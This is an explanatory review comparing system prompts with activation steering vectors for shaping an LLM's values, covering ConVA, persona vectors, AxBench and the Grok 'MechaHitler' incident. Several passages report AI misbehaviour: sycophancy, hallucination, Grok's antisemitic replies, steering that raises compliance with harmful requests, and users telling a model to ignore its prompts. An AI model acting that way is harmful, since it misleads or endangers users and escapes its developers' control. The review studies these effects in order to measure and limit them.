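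Adding εv to e raises w · e by ε|w|, because v points the same way as w and has length 1. To reach the target, w · e + b + ε|w| must equal logit(P₀), which is ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)). Solving for ε gives

ε = (logit(P₀) − w · e − b) / |w|

Suppose P₀ = 0.9, w · e + b = −1 and |w| = 2. Before steering, the classifier gives this hidden state a 27% chance of expressing the value. Since logit(0.9) is about 2.2, the push is (2.2 + 1) / 2, or about 1.6. A token that starts at w · e + b = 1.5 needs a push of about 0.35. One that starts at 3 is already past the target, so the method does not change it.

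Jin and colleagues apply this at every token and at each layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five layers. Steering those layers made the text less fluent, perhaps because by then the model is mostly arranging words.

The last component is a gate. A separate classifier scores how closely the user's question relates to the value, and ConVA steers the model only if the score passes a threshold. A question about the distance to the moon should therefore get the model's ordinary answer.

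Jin and colleagues set both thresholds by hand for each value and model. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the target probability ranged from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security, and the gate's threshold ranged from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. That is a lot of tuning for a method that is appealing partly because its strength is a single number. A target of P₀ = 0.9 means that the classifier is 90% confident that the value is present, not that the value counts for 90% of the decision in the advice.

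### How well ConVA works

The main test used Llama-2-7b-chat and 100 questions per value. Each question offered a choice between an option that fits the value and one that doesn't, such as whether to miss family gatherings to attend networking events. The comparison prompt told the model that it had a high level of the value and defined the value in a phrase. Three human raters read the answers to 100 of the questions, ten per value, and recorded whether each answer matched the intended value.

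| Rater | Role-play prompt | CAA | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49% | 79% |
| 2 | 40% | 52% | 87% |
| 3 | 43% | 47% | 83% |

The raters found 85% to 86% of the CAA answers fluent, compared with at least 99% for the other two methods. In one example about traditional holidays, the CAA answer favoured tradition but contained the error "holays" twice. The ConVA answer called the celebrations a source of joy, and the prompted model's answer praised them but advised balancing them with more modern ones.

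That last answer helps explain the prompt's low score. Llama-2-7b-chat tends to list pros and cons, and a balanced answer doesn't count as prioritising the value. Some sample answers in the paper also stop just before the list begins, so any later recommendation would not have counted. A one-sided answer scores better on this test, but the woman deciding about her festival might prefer a balanced one.

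The prompt was also a weak baseline. It described the model's character without telling it to favour the value in its advice, and Jin and colleagues adjusted ConVA for each value but did not do the same for the prompt. Explicit instructions to favour a value worked reliably on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, as described in the previous section. Those models are far more capable, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a better prompt would have narrowed the gap.

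When Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates a value, then steered it towards that value, ConVA succeeded about as often as it did without the role-play prompt. This fits what Wu and colleagues found, but it is a fairly weak test. Role-play prompts in favour of a value worked only 30% to 43% of the time on this model, so prompts against a value may not have had much effect either.

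ConVA needs its gate to preserve the model's accuracy. On four MMLU subjects, the unsteered model scored 0.476, ConVA with the gate 0.455, and ConVA without it 0.272, which is barely better than guessing among four options. Without the gate, the loss is about 20 points, far more than the five that Han and colleagues allowed when they chose the strength of their vectors.

With the gate, the loss is only about two points, mainly because ConVA does not steer on most of these questions. The test is therefore weak evidence about how ConVA performs when it does steer. Someone who asks whether to give up a steady job to start a business needs advice that reflects the chosen value and gets the facts about loans and taxes right. The low score without the gate is a reason to worry that steered advice would get those facts wrong.

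Jin and colleagues tested ConVA on eight models besides Llama-2-7b-chat, which dates from 2023, and it had the highest success rate for most values on each. The eight include Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. For these six newer models, they list five average gains over the best rival method, from 13.8% to 41.2%. The gains are relative, so 25% could mean a rise from 60% to 75%. ConVA's advantage is evidently not limited to one old model, though even the newest of these models are about two years old.

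GPT-4o wrote the training texts and the test questions, and it also judged all the answers. The judging seems sound, since GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters on 94% of the answers they checked. I am more concerned that the texts and questions came from the same model. A vector learned from GPT-4o's texts about tradition may do especially well on GPT-4o's questions about tradition, and the human ratings can't rule this out because they cover answers to the same questions. A test on real requests for advice, such as those in WildChat, would settle this.

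ConVA steers one value at a time, and the study measures whether that value wins, not by how much. It therefore doesn't show that a vector can make security count for only somewhat more. Jin and colleagues write that in early trials with several values at once, they struggled to give each value its intended weight, which is much the same difficulty that Kim and colleagues had with prompts. They also found that the vectors for security and self-direction point in similar directions, although Schwartz's circle puts the two values in conflict, so pushing towards one might raise the other. (How precise value vectors are in general is a separate question.)

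### Persona vectors

Internal methods can also do things that have no real equivalent in prompting. The best-known examples come from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, July 2025). Its vectors represent character traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and hallucination (making things up), and the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

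The researchers use the description to prepare pairs of opposite instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. The model answers a set of questions under both. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that don't follow their instruction. They then average the hidden states over the words of each remaining answer and subtract one group's average from the other's, as in CAA. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version, 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction gave 100 answers per trait.

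This method takes less work than ConVA's paired texts but controls the context less tightly. Kim and colleagues got only limited control when they adapted it to Schwartz values, so for value steering it is mainly of interest for monitoring and training.

To monitor a trait, a researcher measures how far a model's hidden states extend along the trait's vector, a quantity called the projection. For the vector v = (2, 0), a hidden state of (1.5, 3) has a projection of 1.5. A rising projection suggests that the trait is getting stronger, and the researcher can track it without having a judge read every answer.

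In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. They had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average hidden state across those roles from the model's ordinary hidden state. The further a role had moved a model from the assistant end of the resulting direction, the more likely the model was to give a harmful answer to a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

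They also used the measurement to decide when to steer. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum, τ, for the projection and acts only when a hidden state falls below it:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v, which raises the projection to 2. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes. ConVA's smallest push follows the same principle, but here the minimum is a value the model often reaches by itself, and Lu and colleagues capped only 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

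Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play characters who would comply with harmful requests. It did not lower scores for general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions or emotional intelligence. Steering without a gate therefore doesn't have to be as destructive as it was for ConVA. However, keeping a model close to its default character is probably easier than moving it towards a value it doesn't normally favour.

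A projection can mislead if one takes the vector's name too literally. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), fine-tuning a model on advice written by people moved its answers up by 2.4 standard deviations on the "impolite" vector and 1.5 on the "evil" one, more likely because people give blunter advice than chatbots do than because the model became malicious. The sycophancy vector also barely separated advice that challenged the user from advice that did not, ranking them correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone monitoring values such as security or tradition this way would need to check the projections against the model's actual answers.

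Researchers can also project texts onto a vector before training on them, to find those likely to teach a model an unwanted trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that vector-based filters reduced sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B more than influence functions, an established way of estimating how each training example affects a model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found more mixed results. It used eight trait vectors to compare two kinds of training text about the same seven facts, and only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two every time.

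The most surprising use is preventative steering, in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tests this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hallucinated more after it was fine-tuned on 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93%. Steering the finished model enough to bring hallucination back down cut that accuracy to 37%, whereas preventative steering kept it at 79% and left the MMLU score intact.

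A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out other changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on three models and also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, compliance on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much bigger change than the one in hallucination. Much of this drop may have come from restoring refusals that the fine-tuning data had weakened. With the sycophancy vector, compliance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Coherence and MMLU scores barely changed in any of these runs. Jin and colleagues measured only fluency and MMLU when they checked ConVA for side effects.

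## The case that prompts are the stronger tool

Jin and colleagues compared ConVA with a weak prompt. A fairer comparison would put similar effort into the prompt and score every method on the same targets. Researchers who have come closer to this have mostly found that prompts work better, probably because developers train models extensively to follow written instructions but not to handle a vector added to their hidden states.

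### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which tested twelve ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. It used two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion weights, and studied two layers in each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts included the Golden Gate Bridge and computer code with syntax errors.

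Each concept came with 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's instruction. The test instructions were ordinary requests unrelated to the concept. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers used five instructions per concept to choose the strength and another five to score the result.

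An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it addressed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that praises the Golden Gate Bridge in perfect English but ignores a request for a soup recipe therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

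These are the main results, averaged over the two layers in each model:

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds text to the input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
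| Difference in means | Adds a vector calculated as in CAA | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a feature found without labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds a classifier's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On the smaller model, prompting and the best fine-tuning method performed equally well. On the larger one, prompting improved by half while most of the other methods barely changed. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so prompts benefit from progress that does little for steering vectors. However, two models are not enough to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards.

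A linear classifier's accuracy is poor evidence that its direction will steer a model's values well. Given one text with a concept and one without, the linear probe ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, as well as any method in the study, but adding its direction to the activations hardly steered the model. ConVA also takes its vector from a linear classifier, but it uses carefully matched texts and adjusts the steering strength for each token, so this result may not apply to it.

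### Sparse autoencoders

The low score for sparse autoencoders disappointed many interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. For a hidden state x, it computes

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

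Here z lists how active each feature is, σ sets weak activity to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most of z at zero. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so after training, another language model usually guesses a label for each feature from the texts that activate it. To steer, a researcher increases the activity of one feature.

If a feature's label is wrong, the researcher amplifies the wrong concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that poor labels had made feature steering look worse than it is. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, and kept the best matches. When they reran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, the features matched to tags from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had.

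This is only a partial rebuttal. Prompts did better with the clearer labels too, and Jørgensen and Hansen write that their method is "still not fully competitive with prompting". The gap in the concept score mostly closed, so most of the remaining overall gap must have come from steered answers being less relevant or less fluent. That fits their description of feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

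They also point out that the comparison can seem unfair, since training prepares models to respond to prompts. That matters to a researcher who wants to know what a model's activations encode, but a developer choosing a tool has no reason to discount the advantage that training gives prompts.

### Broad and specific targets

Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow, which may have helped prompts. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), using targets at three levels of detail. The broadest level sets what to express, the middle level sets how to express it, and the narrowest requires particular words. For example, one personality target was autonomy at the broadest level, autonomy shown through the speaker's own choices at the middle level, and the word "self-authored" at the narrowest. For one sentiment target, the three levels were enthusiasm,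 celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray".

The benchmark, SteerEval, has eight targets at each level in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. An LLM judge scored answers from 0 to 4 for the same three qualities as in AxBench, and the researchers again took the harmonic mean. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages over the three domains were as follows. (They come from the full table of results, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the vectors.)

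| Method | Broad | Middle | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, is a steering vector trained on pairs of better and worse answers. It tied with the best prompt at the broad level but fell behind as the target became more specific. The difference-in-means vector almost never produced the required words. On the other two models, prompts with three examples led even at the broad level, by 3.08 to 2.79 on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.33 to 2.87 on Llama-3.1-8B.

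A prompt can name the word "hooray", and the model can copy it from its input and put it where it fits. A difference-in-means vector averages over dozens of answers, so it carries their shared festive tone as well as any trace of the word. The developer then adds the vector at every token, although the word needs to appear only once. This explanation is simpler than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that finer targets need deeper processing. A prompt can also express conditions, such as "mention the cost only if the user asks", whereas a fixed vector has only a direction and a strength.

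The implications for values are less clear, because "give tradition more weight" is a fairly broad target. Personality is the SteerEval domain closest to values, and RePS did better there than in the other two domains. At the middle level on Gemma, it scored 3.48 for personality, compared with 3.27 for the better prompt, but prompts with three examples still beat it on the other two models.

Newer vectors have narrowed the gap further. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference in means and filters out directions along which other concepts also vary. In its October 2026 results, a one-line prompt still beat the vector on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. The vector won on the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, scoring 83.1 to the prompt's 75.2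 on Llama and 82.4 to 70.4 on Gemma, out of 100. It also beat the prompt on truthfulness by about 20 points on both models.

The prompt was at a disadvantage in that study, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector for each trait but used only a short instruction as the prompt. Still, prompts do not beat vectors on every kind of target. Their advantage is clearest when the developer's request is specific, such as wanting a model to favour personal security but not national security, or fairness according to need and not effort.

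### Prompts for Schwartz values

Three other studies cover Schwartz values, which these benchmarks do not, and they suggest that value prompts shift a model's answers in an orderly way. They did not test internal interventions, so they don't show that prompts work better than vectors.

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had a model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. A classifier checked whether each value was present before and after the model's reply. For each value, they counted the dialogues that gained it (G), retained it (R), lost it (L) or never had it (N), and computed

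S = G + R − L − N/2

They then rescaled S so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. With a plain request for a short response, 175 dialogues gained self-direction, 192 retained it, 118 lost it and 515 never had it. That gives S = −8.5, or 0.39 after rescaling. When the prompt asked for a response in line with self-direction, 550 gained it, 292 retained it, 18 lost it and 140 never had it, which gives S = 754, or 0.85 after rescaling.

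The average score across the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The score rose for every value, though for conformity it only went from 0.44 to 0.54. Conformity also hardly moved in VALUEFLOW. The prompt named the value without defining it. The questionnaire study by Moore and colleagues did the same, but there the relevant word often had less influence than unrelated ones. The difference may be because a model has more room to bring in a value when it writes a free reply than when it rates a fixed statement.

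However, the measurement is weak. The classifier had to label test sentences as aligned with, neutral towards or opposed to a value, and for self-direction, the value with the largest gain, it was correct only 52% of the time. It might also have given high scores to replies that simply repeated the value's name. Abbo and Belpaeme tested one model with 13 billion parameters, an uncensored one chosen so that safety training would not interfere.

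In *Teaching Values to Machines* (May 2026), Yehudai, Rozen and Gera asked whether values prompted in language models relate to each other as values do in people. Their prompts had the form "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a definition. Seven models answered more than five million questions from psychological tests, both without a value prompt and with one for each of the ten values.

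For each model, the researchers combined answers from the different prompts into a simulated population, then calculated how strongly the population's Portrait Values Questionnaire scores for each pair of values correlated. They mapped the values, placing closely related ones near each other, then rotated and scaled the map to fit the one from human studies as closely as possible. Their similarity score is 1 minus the remaining mismatch. With the best mix of prompts, the score ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and all seven models reproduced the circle.

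At least when a prompt sets the dominant value, a language model's expressed values largely follow the same circular pattern as people's. But part of the match may come from shared wording, since the prompts and the questionnaire both draw on Schwartz's descriptions of the values.

The match with humans was weaker for how values relate to other answers, such as which charities a person would support. The researchers correlated each model's whole pattern of these relationships with the human pattern. The correlation averaged 0.78 for a game about giving to charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness towards others, on which Llama-3-8B showed essentially no match (−0.04). All of these results come from answers to questions, not observed acts.

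Yehudai and colleagues also tried replacing the description of a value with a questionnaire that a model prompted with that value had filled in. The average match with human value-behaviour patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42, although GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire. A prompt that states the value directly seems more reliable than one that leaves the model to infer it.

The third study, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, supplied the 93 out of 100 and 20 out of 20 results described earlier. Its questions come from 36 scenarios, each setting two opposing Schwartz values against each other. In one, an upstream country plans a huge water project that would secure its dominance of the region but devastate downstream ecosystems.

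Prompting a model to answer as a supporter of a value instead of an opponent raised the value's expression by an average of 2.46 points on a six-point scale. The gap was smallest for security, at 1.58, and largest for power, at 3.20. Even the smallest gap is a big shift. Seven of the 100 cases broke the expected order, four with ties and three with small reversals. Undergraduates' ratings agreed with the LLM judge's about as well as with one another.

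The explicit instructions in this study were extreme, since they told the model to let a single supreme principle govern its whole outlook. The study doesn't test whether a milder instruction would produce a milder shift.

### Access, legibility and cost

Prompts also have a practical advantage that benchmark scores do not measure. A customer who builds a family-advice service on a commercial model can prompt the model to respect tradition, but can add a steering vector only if the provider allows it.

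A prompt is also easy to audit. A lawyer or a parent can read "give weight to the user's family obligations" and object to it, but they would need further tests to learn what a vector of 3,584 numbers does. A developer can also change a prompt immediately, without collecting new examples or training anything.

Steering vectors need less memory and computation than prompts, which their supporters sometimes cite as an advantage, but the difference is small. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates the overhead for a model with 7 billion weights in a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens adds about 2.5% to the memory that holds the conversation, compared with 0.02% for a vector and 0.39% for a small LoRA adapter. The prompt adds 0.06% to the computation for each new token, and the vector adds 0.0002%.

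These are rough estimates, and a prompt adds proportionally more computation in short conversations. A 400-token prompt adds 1.56% at 512 tokens but only 0.06% at about 16,000. In most applications, the work of building, storing and integrating a vector will probably matter more than this added computation. Wu, also AxBench's first author, concludes that researchers should stop treating efficiency as an obvious advantage of steering vectors.

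### Grok in July 2025

An incident in July 2025 shows that a few lines of system prompt can strongly change the values a deployed model expresses, and that the result can be far from what the developer intended. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. PolitiFact recounts that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's public system prompt instructing it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that Grok's answers had moved to the right.

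That same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users. xAI paused the replies that evening.

xAI blamed a different set of instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts. In the apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot. The update, it said, was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. xAI ran experiments to find the responsible lines, including ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes.

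The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's findings. The company singled out three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

Two of these lines are only about style, and none is an instruction to express hatred of anyone. xAI said they led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. On a social network, an instruction to match the tone of a post can lead a model to agree with an extremist.

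This is a company's explanation of its own failure, and outsiders cannot rerun the system as it was that night. A New York Times test offers more independent evidence that Grok's prompts mattered. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, the prompt updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without these prompts answered much more neutrally.

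So the prompts had a large but uneven effect, and xAI says it did not want the worst results. xAI could correct the fault quickly by deleting the old code, and it published the new system prompt. A week later, as Willison noted, it edited the prompt again to deal with another fault, in which the newer Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Being able to change prompts so easily is a practical advantage, but it also carries a risk. In May, according to The Decoder, one employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public.

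Being able to read the prompt helped less than one might expect. The harmful lines came from upstream code, so someone who read only the published prompt may not have seen them. Even with the full text, xAI needed experiments to learn which lines were responsible. A developer auditing a value prompt therefore has to both read it and test it on the kinds of messages users will send.

### What the benchmarks leave out

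Most of the evidence for prompts comes from single answers and from concepts, such as a bridge, that don't conflict with anything a model learned in post-training. A request to favour power over the welfare of others might. Abbo and Belpaeme avoided this problem by using an uncensored model. In the study of value conflicts, the models remained slightly negative about power and conformity on average even when prompted to affirm those values. None of the ten models turned negative overall about self-direction or universalism when prompted to criticise them.

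Opposition can also come from the user. In the tests on Gemma 3 27B described in the previous section, prompts did better than vectors until users told the model to ignore the prompts, and then did much worse. AxBench doesn't include hostile users, so its ranking is weak evidence about which method suits a service whose customers will try to undo the model's values.

The benchmarks also check for only a few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures only fluency and instruction following beyond the target concept. A prompt or vector that also raised conformity whenever a developer asked for security would lose no points. Xu and colleagues likewise tested one target at a time and only the first reply. AxBench's answers stop after 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, which gives a prompt's influence little time to fade.

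## The view that prompts and steering vectors share a mechanism

Prompts and steering vectors both work by changing a model's activations. Some researchers start from this fact, while supporters of each method have mostly treated the two as rivals. If a model has an internal direction for tradition, prompting it to favor tradition may push its hidden states along that direction, much as adding a steering vector does. These researchers then ask which changes both methods make and which only one makes.

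### Two vectors for each value

In a study that first appeared in September 2025, Han and colleagues built two vectors for each of the ten Schwartz values, using the same real user queries for both. The *unprompted vector* comes from a model's answers under an empty system prompt, and the *prompted vector* comes from its answers under a system prompt with an instruction to prioritise the value. Each vector is the usual difference in means between answers that express the value and answers that don't. The researchers drew these instructions at random from 500 variants so that no single wording would shape the result.

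The two vectors for the same value pointed partly in the same direction. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a moderate overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

To find out what each vector does without the other, the researchers removed the overlap by projection. If u is the unprompted vector and p the prompted one, the part of p that owes nothing to u is

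p − [(p · u) / (u · u)] u

Suppose u = (2, 1) and p = (1, 3). Then p · u = 5 and u · u = 5, so the fraction is 1 and the remainder of p is (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). This is perpendicular to u, since −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. If we instead project u onto p, then p · p = 10, so the fraction is 0.5 and the remainder of u is (2, 1) − (0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −0.5).

The researchers then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four vectors and measured how far its scores rose, averaged over the ten values. These are the results in English:

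| Vector added | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free-form answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two vectors eliminated almost all of the unprompted vector's effect on the questionnaire, but less than half of the prompted vector's. The prompted vector seems to contain most of what makes the unprompted one work, plus something extra. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

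In the free-form results, the two full vectors did about equally well, and so did the two remainders. Averages over five languages look much the same. The extra component in the prompted vector therefore seems to help a model pick a higher number on a rating scale more than it changes what the model writes. The choice between the two vectors may matter less to a developer who cares about written advice than the questionnaire results suggest.

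### What the two vectors share

If the overlap carries the meaning of the values, the ten shared directions should be arranged roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts. Han and colleagues reduced these directions to a two-dimensional map and scored its fit to the circle much as Yehudai and colleagues did, where 1 is a perfect fit.

With the values grouped into Schwartz's four broad domains, the fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for random directions. With all ten values kept separate, it was 0.29 compared with 0.23. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the ten-value fit was 0.254, and random directions scored 0.247. The broad pattern is there, but the evidence for the detailed order of the circle is thin. The directions that separate the two vectors showed no circle, which does support the idea that the meaning lies in the shared part. (Whether steering towards one value also raises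 its neighbours is a different test.)

Better evidence comes from changing the activity of the model's neurons, the small units inside each layer that add to the residual stream when active. The researchers picked out neurons that push the residual stream along the shared direction and multiplied their activity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised questionnaire scores by 1.28 points. Amplifying neurons specific to the prompted vector raised scores by 0.66 points, and amplifying those specific to the unprompted vector raised them by only 0.03. The shared neurons also had the largest effect in Llama, but the three groups had nearly equal effects in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

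It is harder to establish what these neurons respond to. The researchers had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each neuron from the texts that activate it most. Only 5% to 9% of the neurons they checked had a recognisable connection to values. Some examples are appealing, such as a neuron on the unprompted side of tradition that responds to community events and festivals, but another neuron listed for the same side responds to the word "standard".

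### Differences in wording

Steering with the unprompted vector produced more varied language than steering with the prompted one. When Han and colleagues steered towards tradition, common words included "traditions", "honor" and "heritage" with the prompted vector, and "experience", "local" and "significance" with the unprompted vector. A woman asking about her family's festival might find advice steered with the prompted vector more like a lecture on tradition than a reply to her.

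One measure of variety is the share of two-word sequences in the answers that are distinct. The share was similar with the unprompted vector (0.362) and the prompted one (0.342). After the researchers removed the overlap between the two vectors, it was 0.402 with the unprompted remainder and 0.203 with the prompted one. However, the unprompted remainder hardly changed the questionnaire scores, so its answers may be varied partly because they are close to the model's ordinary writing.

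The prompts account for some of the repetition. The researchers rewrote them to describe behaviour without naming the value. For achievement, the new prompt was about seeking out difficult tasks and setting demanding objectives. Vectors built from these prompts gave a share of 0.348, up from 0.280 with the original prompts and about equal to the 0.346 for unprompted vectors in the same test. Other measures of variety recovered only partly. A developer who wants less formulaic advice could therefore try prompts that describe what a person with the value does before turning to internal methods.

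### The compliance component

Subtracting the unprompted vector from the prompted one shows what prompting adds for each value. The ten differences resembled one another. Their average cosine similarity was 0.476 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular), and a single direction accounted for 48% to 68% of the variation among them. Because power and universalism share this component, it can't be specific to either. Han and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to comply with instructions.

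The way the vectors were built suggests why the prompted vector would also capture obedience. Under a prompt for tradition, the answers that express tradition are also the ones that followed the prompt, so subtracting the other answers from them captures both tradition and obedience. The unprompted vector avoids this because there is no value prompt to obey.

A comparison with persona vectors supports the same conclusion. The prompted vector for power had a similarity of 0.23 with a persona vector for altruism, which also comes from prompted answers. The unprompted vector for power had a similarity of 0.03 with the same persona vector. Power and altruism have little in common as ideas, so the higher similarity probably comes from the prompting.

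If the component is about compliance, strengthening it should help a model follow instructions unrelated to values. The researchers tested this in two ways. In a translation test, a model had to translate an English sentence into Spanish or French and refer to a person of unspecified gender as a man or a woman, as instructed. In a formatting test, it had to follow rules that a program can check, such as including certain keywords or limiting punctuation.

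| Model | Translation, unsteered | Translation, steered | Formatting, unsteered | Formatting, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 45% | 28.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 52% | 30.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not reported | Not reported | 20.9% | 9.6% |

These figures are for the strongest setting. At half that strength, the translation scores barely moved.

The researchers conclude that the component brings out abilities a model already has rather than creating new ones. That fits the translation results, but it doesn't explain why formatting accuracy halved in two of the three models. Llama followed the punctuation rules 82% of the time without steering and 38% with it, so it already had the ability. The component may reflect a readiness to take on a described character more than general obedience, or the steering may have been strong enough to damage the text. These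 tests don't establish that "compliance" is the right name for the component.

Strengthening the component also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers should check that vectors built from prompted answers are safe before using them.

### Comparing a prompt with a vector directly

All of these results compare two kinds of vector, rather than a vector with a prompt. A prompted vector is one fixed direction, averaged over thousands of answers, whereas a prompt can act differently on every question and every word. The overlap between the two vectors is consistent with prompts and steering sharing a mechanism, but it doesn't measure how much of a prompt's effect a vector can reproduce.

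Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured this more directly. They gave three language models and three models that also process images the same material under different instructions. For example, a model read 1,920 short stories after a question about their topic, and again after a question about the emotion they express. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last input token, then looked for the simplest mathematical rule that turns the states under one prompt into those under the other.

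The simplest rule they tried adds the same vector to every hidden state, as CAA does. More complex rules also rotate the whole set of states, stretch it, or mix its numbers in new proportions. The most complex was a small neural network. They fitted each rule on some of the stories and tested it on others.

Adding a fixed vector explained more of the change than any of the further steps did, especially in the early layers. When the researchers gave the model one prompt and replaced its hidden state at a single layer with the shifted version, its answers also moved towards those it gave under the other prompt.

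But adding a fixed vector can't change the distances between the stories' hidden states. If two stories have hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 2), they are 2 apart, and adding (5, 5) to both leaves them 2 apart. A prompt about emotion changes these distances, moving joyful stories closer together and away from sad ones. To reproduce most of this regrouping, the researchers needed a rule that mixes the numbers within each hidden state, and that rule also brought the answers closer to those of the real prompt.

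These questions were about topics, styles and the number of people in a picture, and nobody has run the same analysis on value prompts. If the result carries over, a value vector might make every answer lean towards tradition, while a prompt could also help the model separate questions that involve tradition from those that don't. ConVA needs a separate gate to make that distinction.

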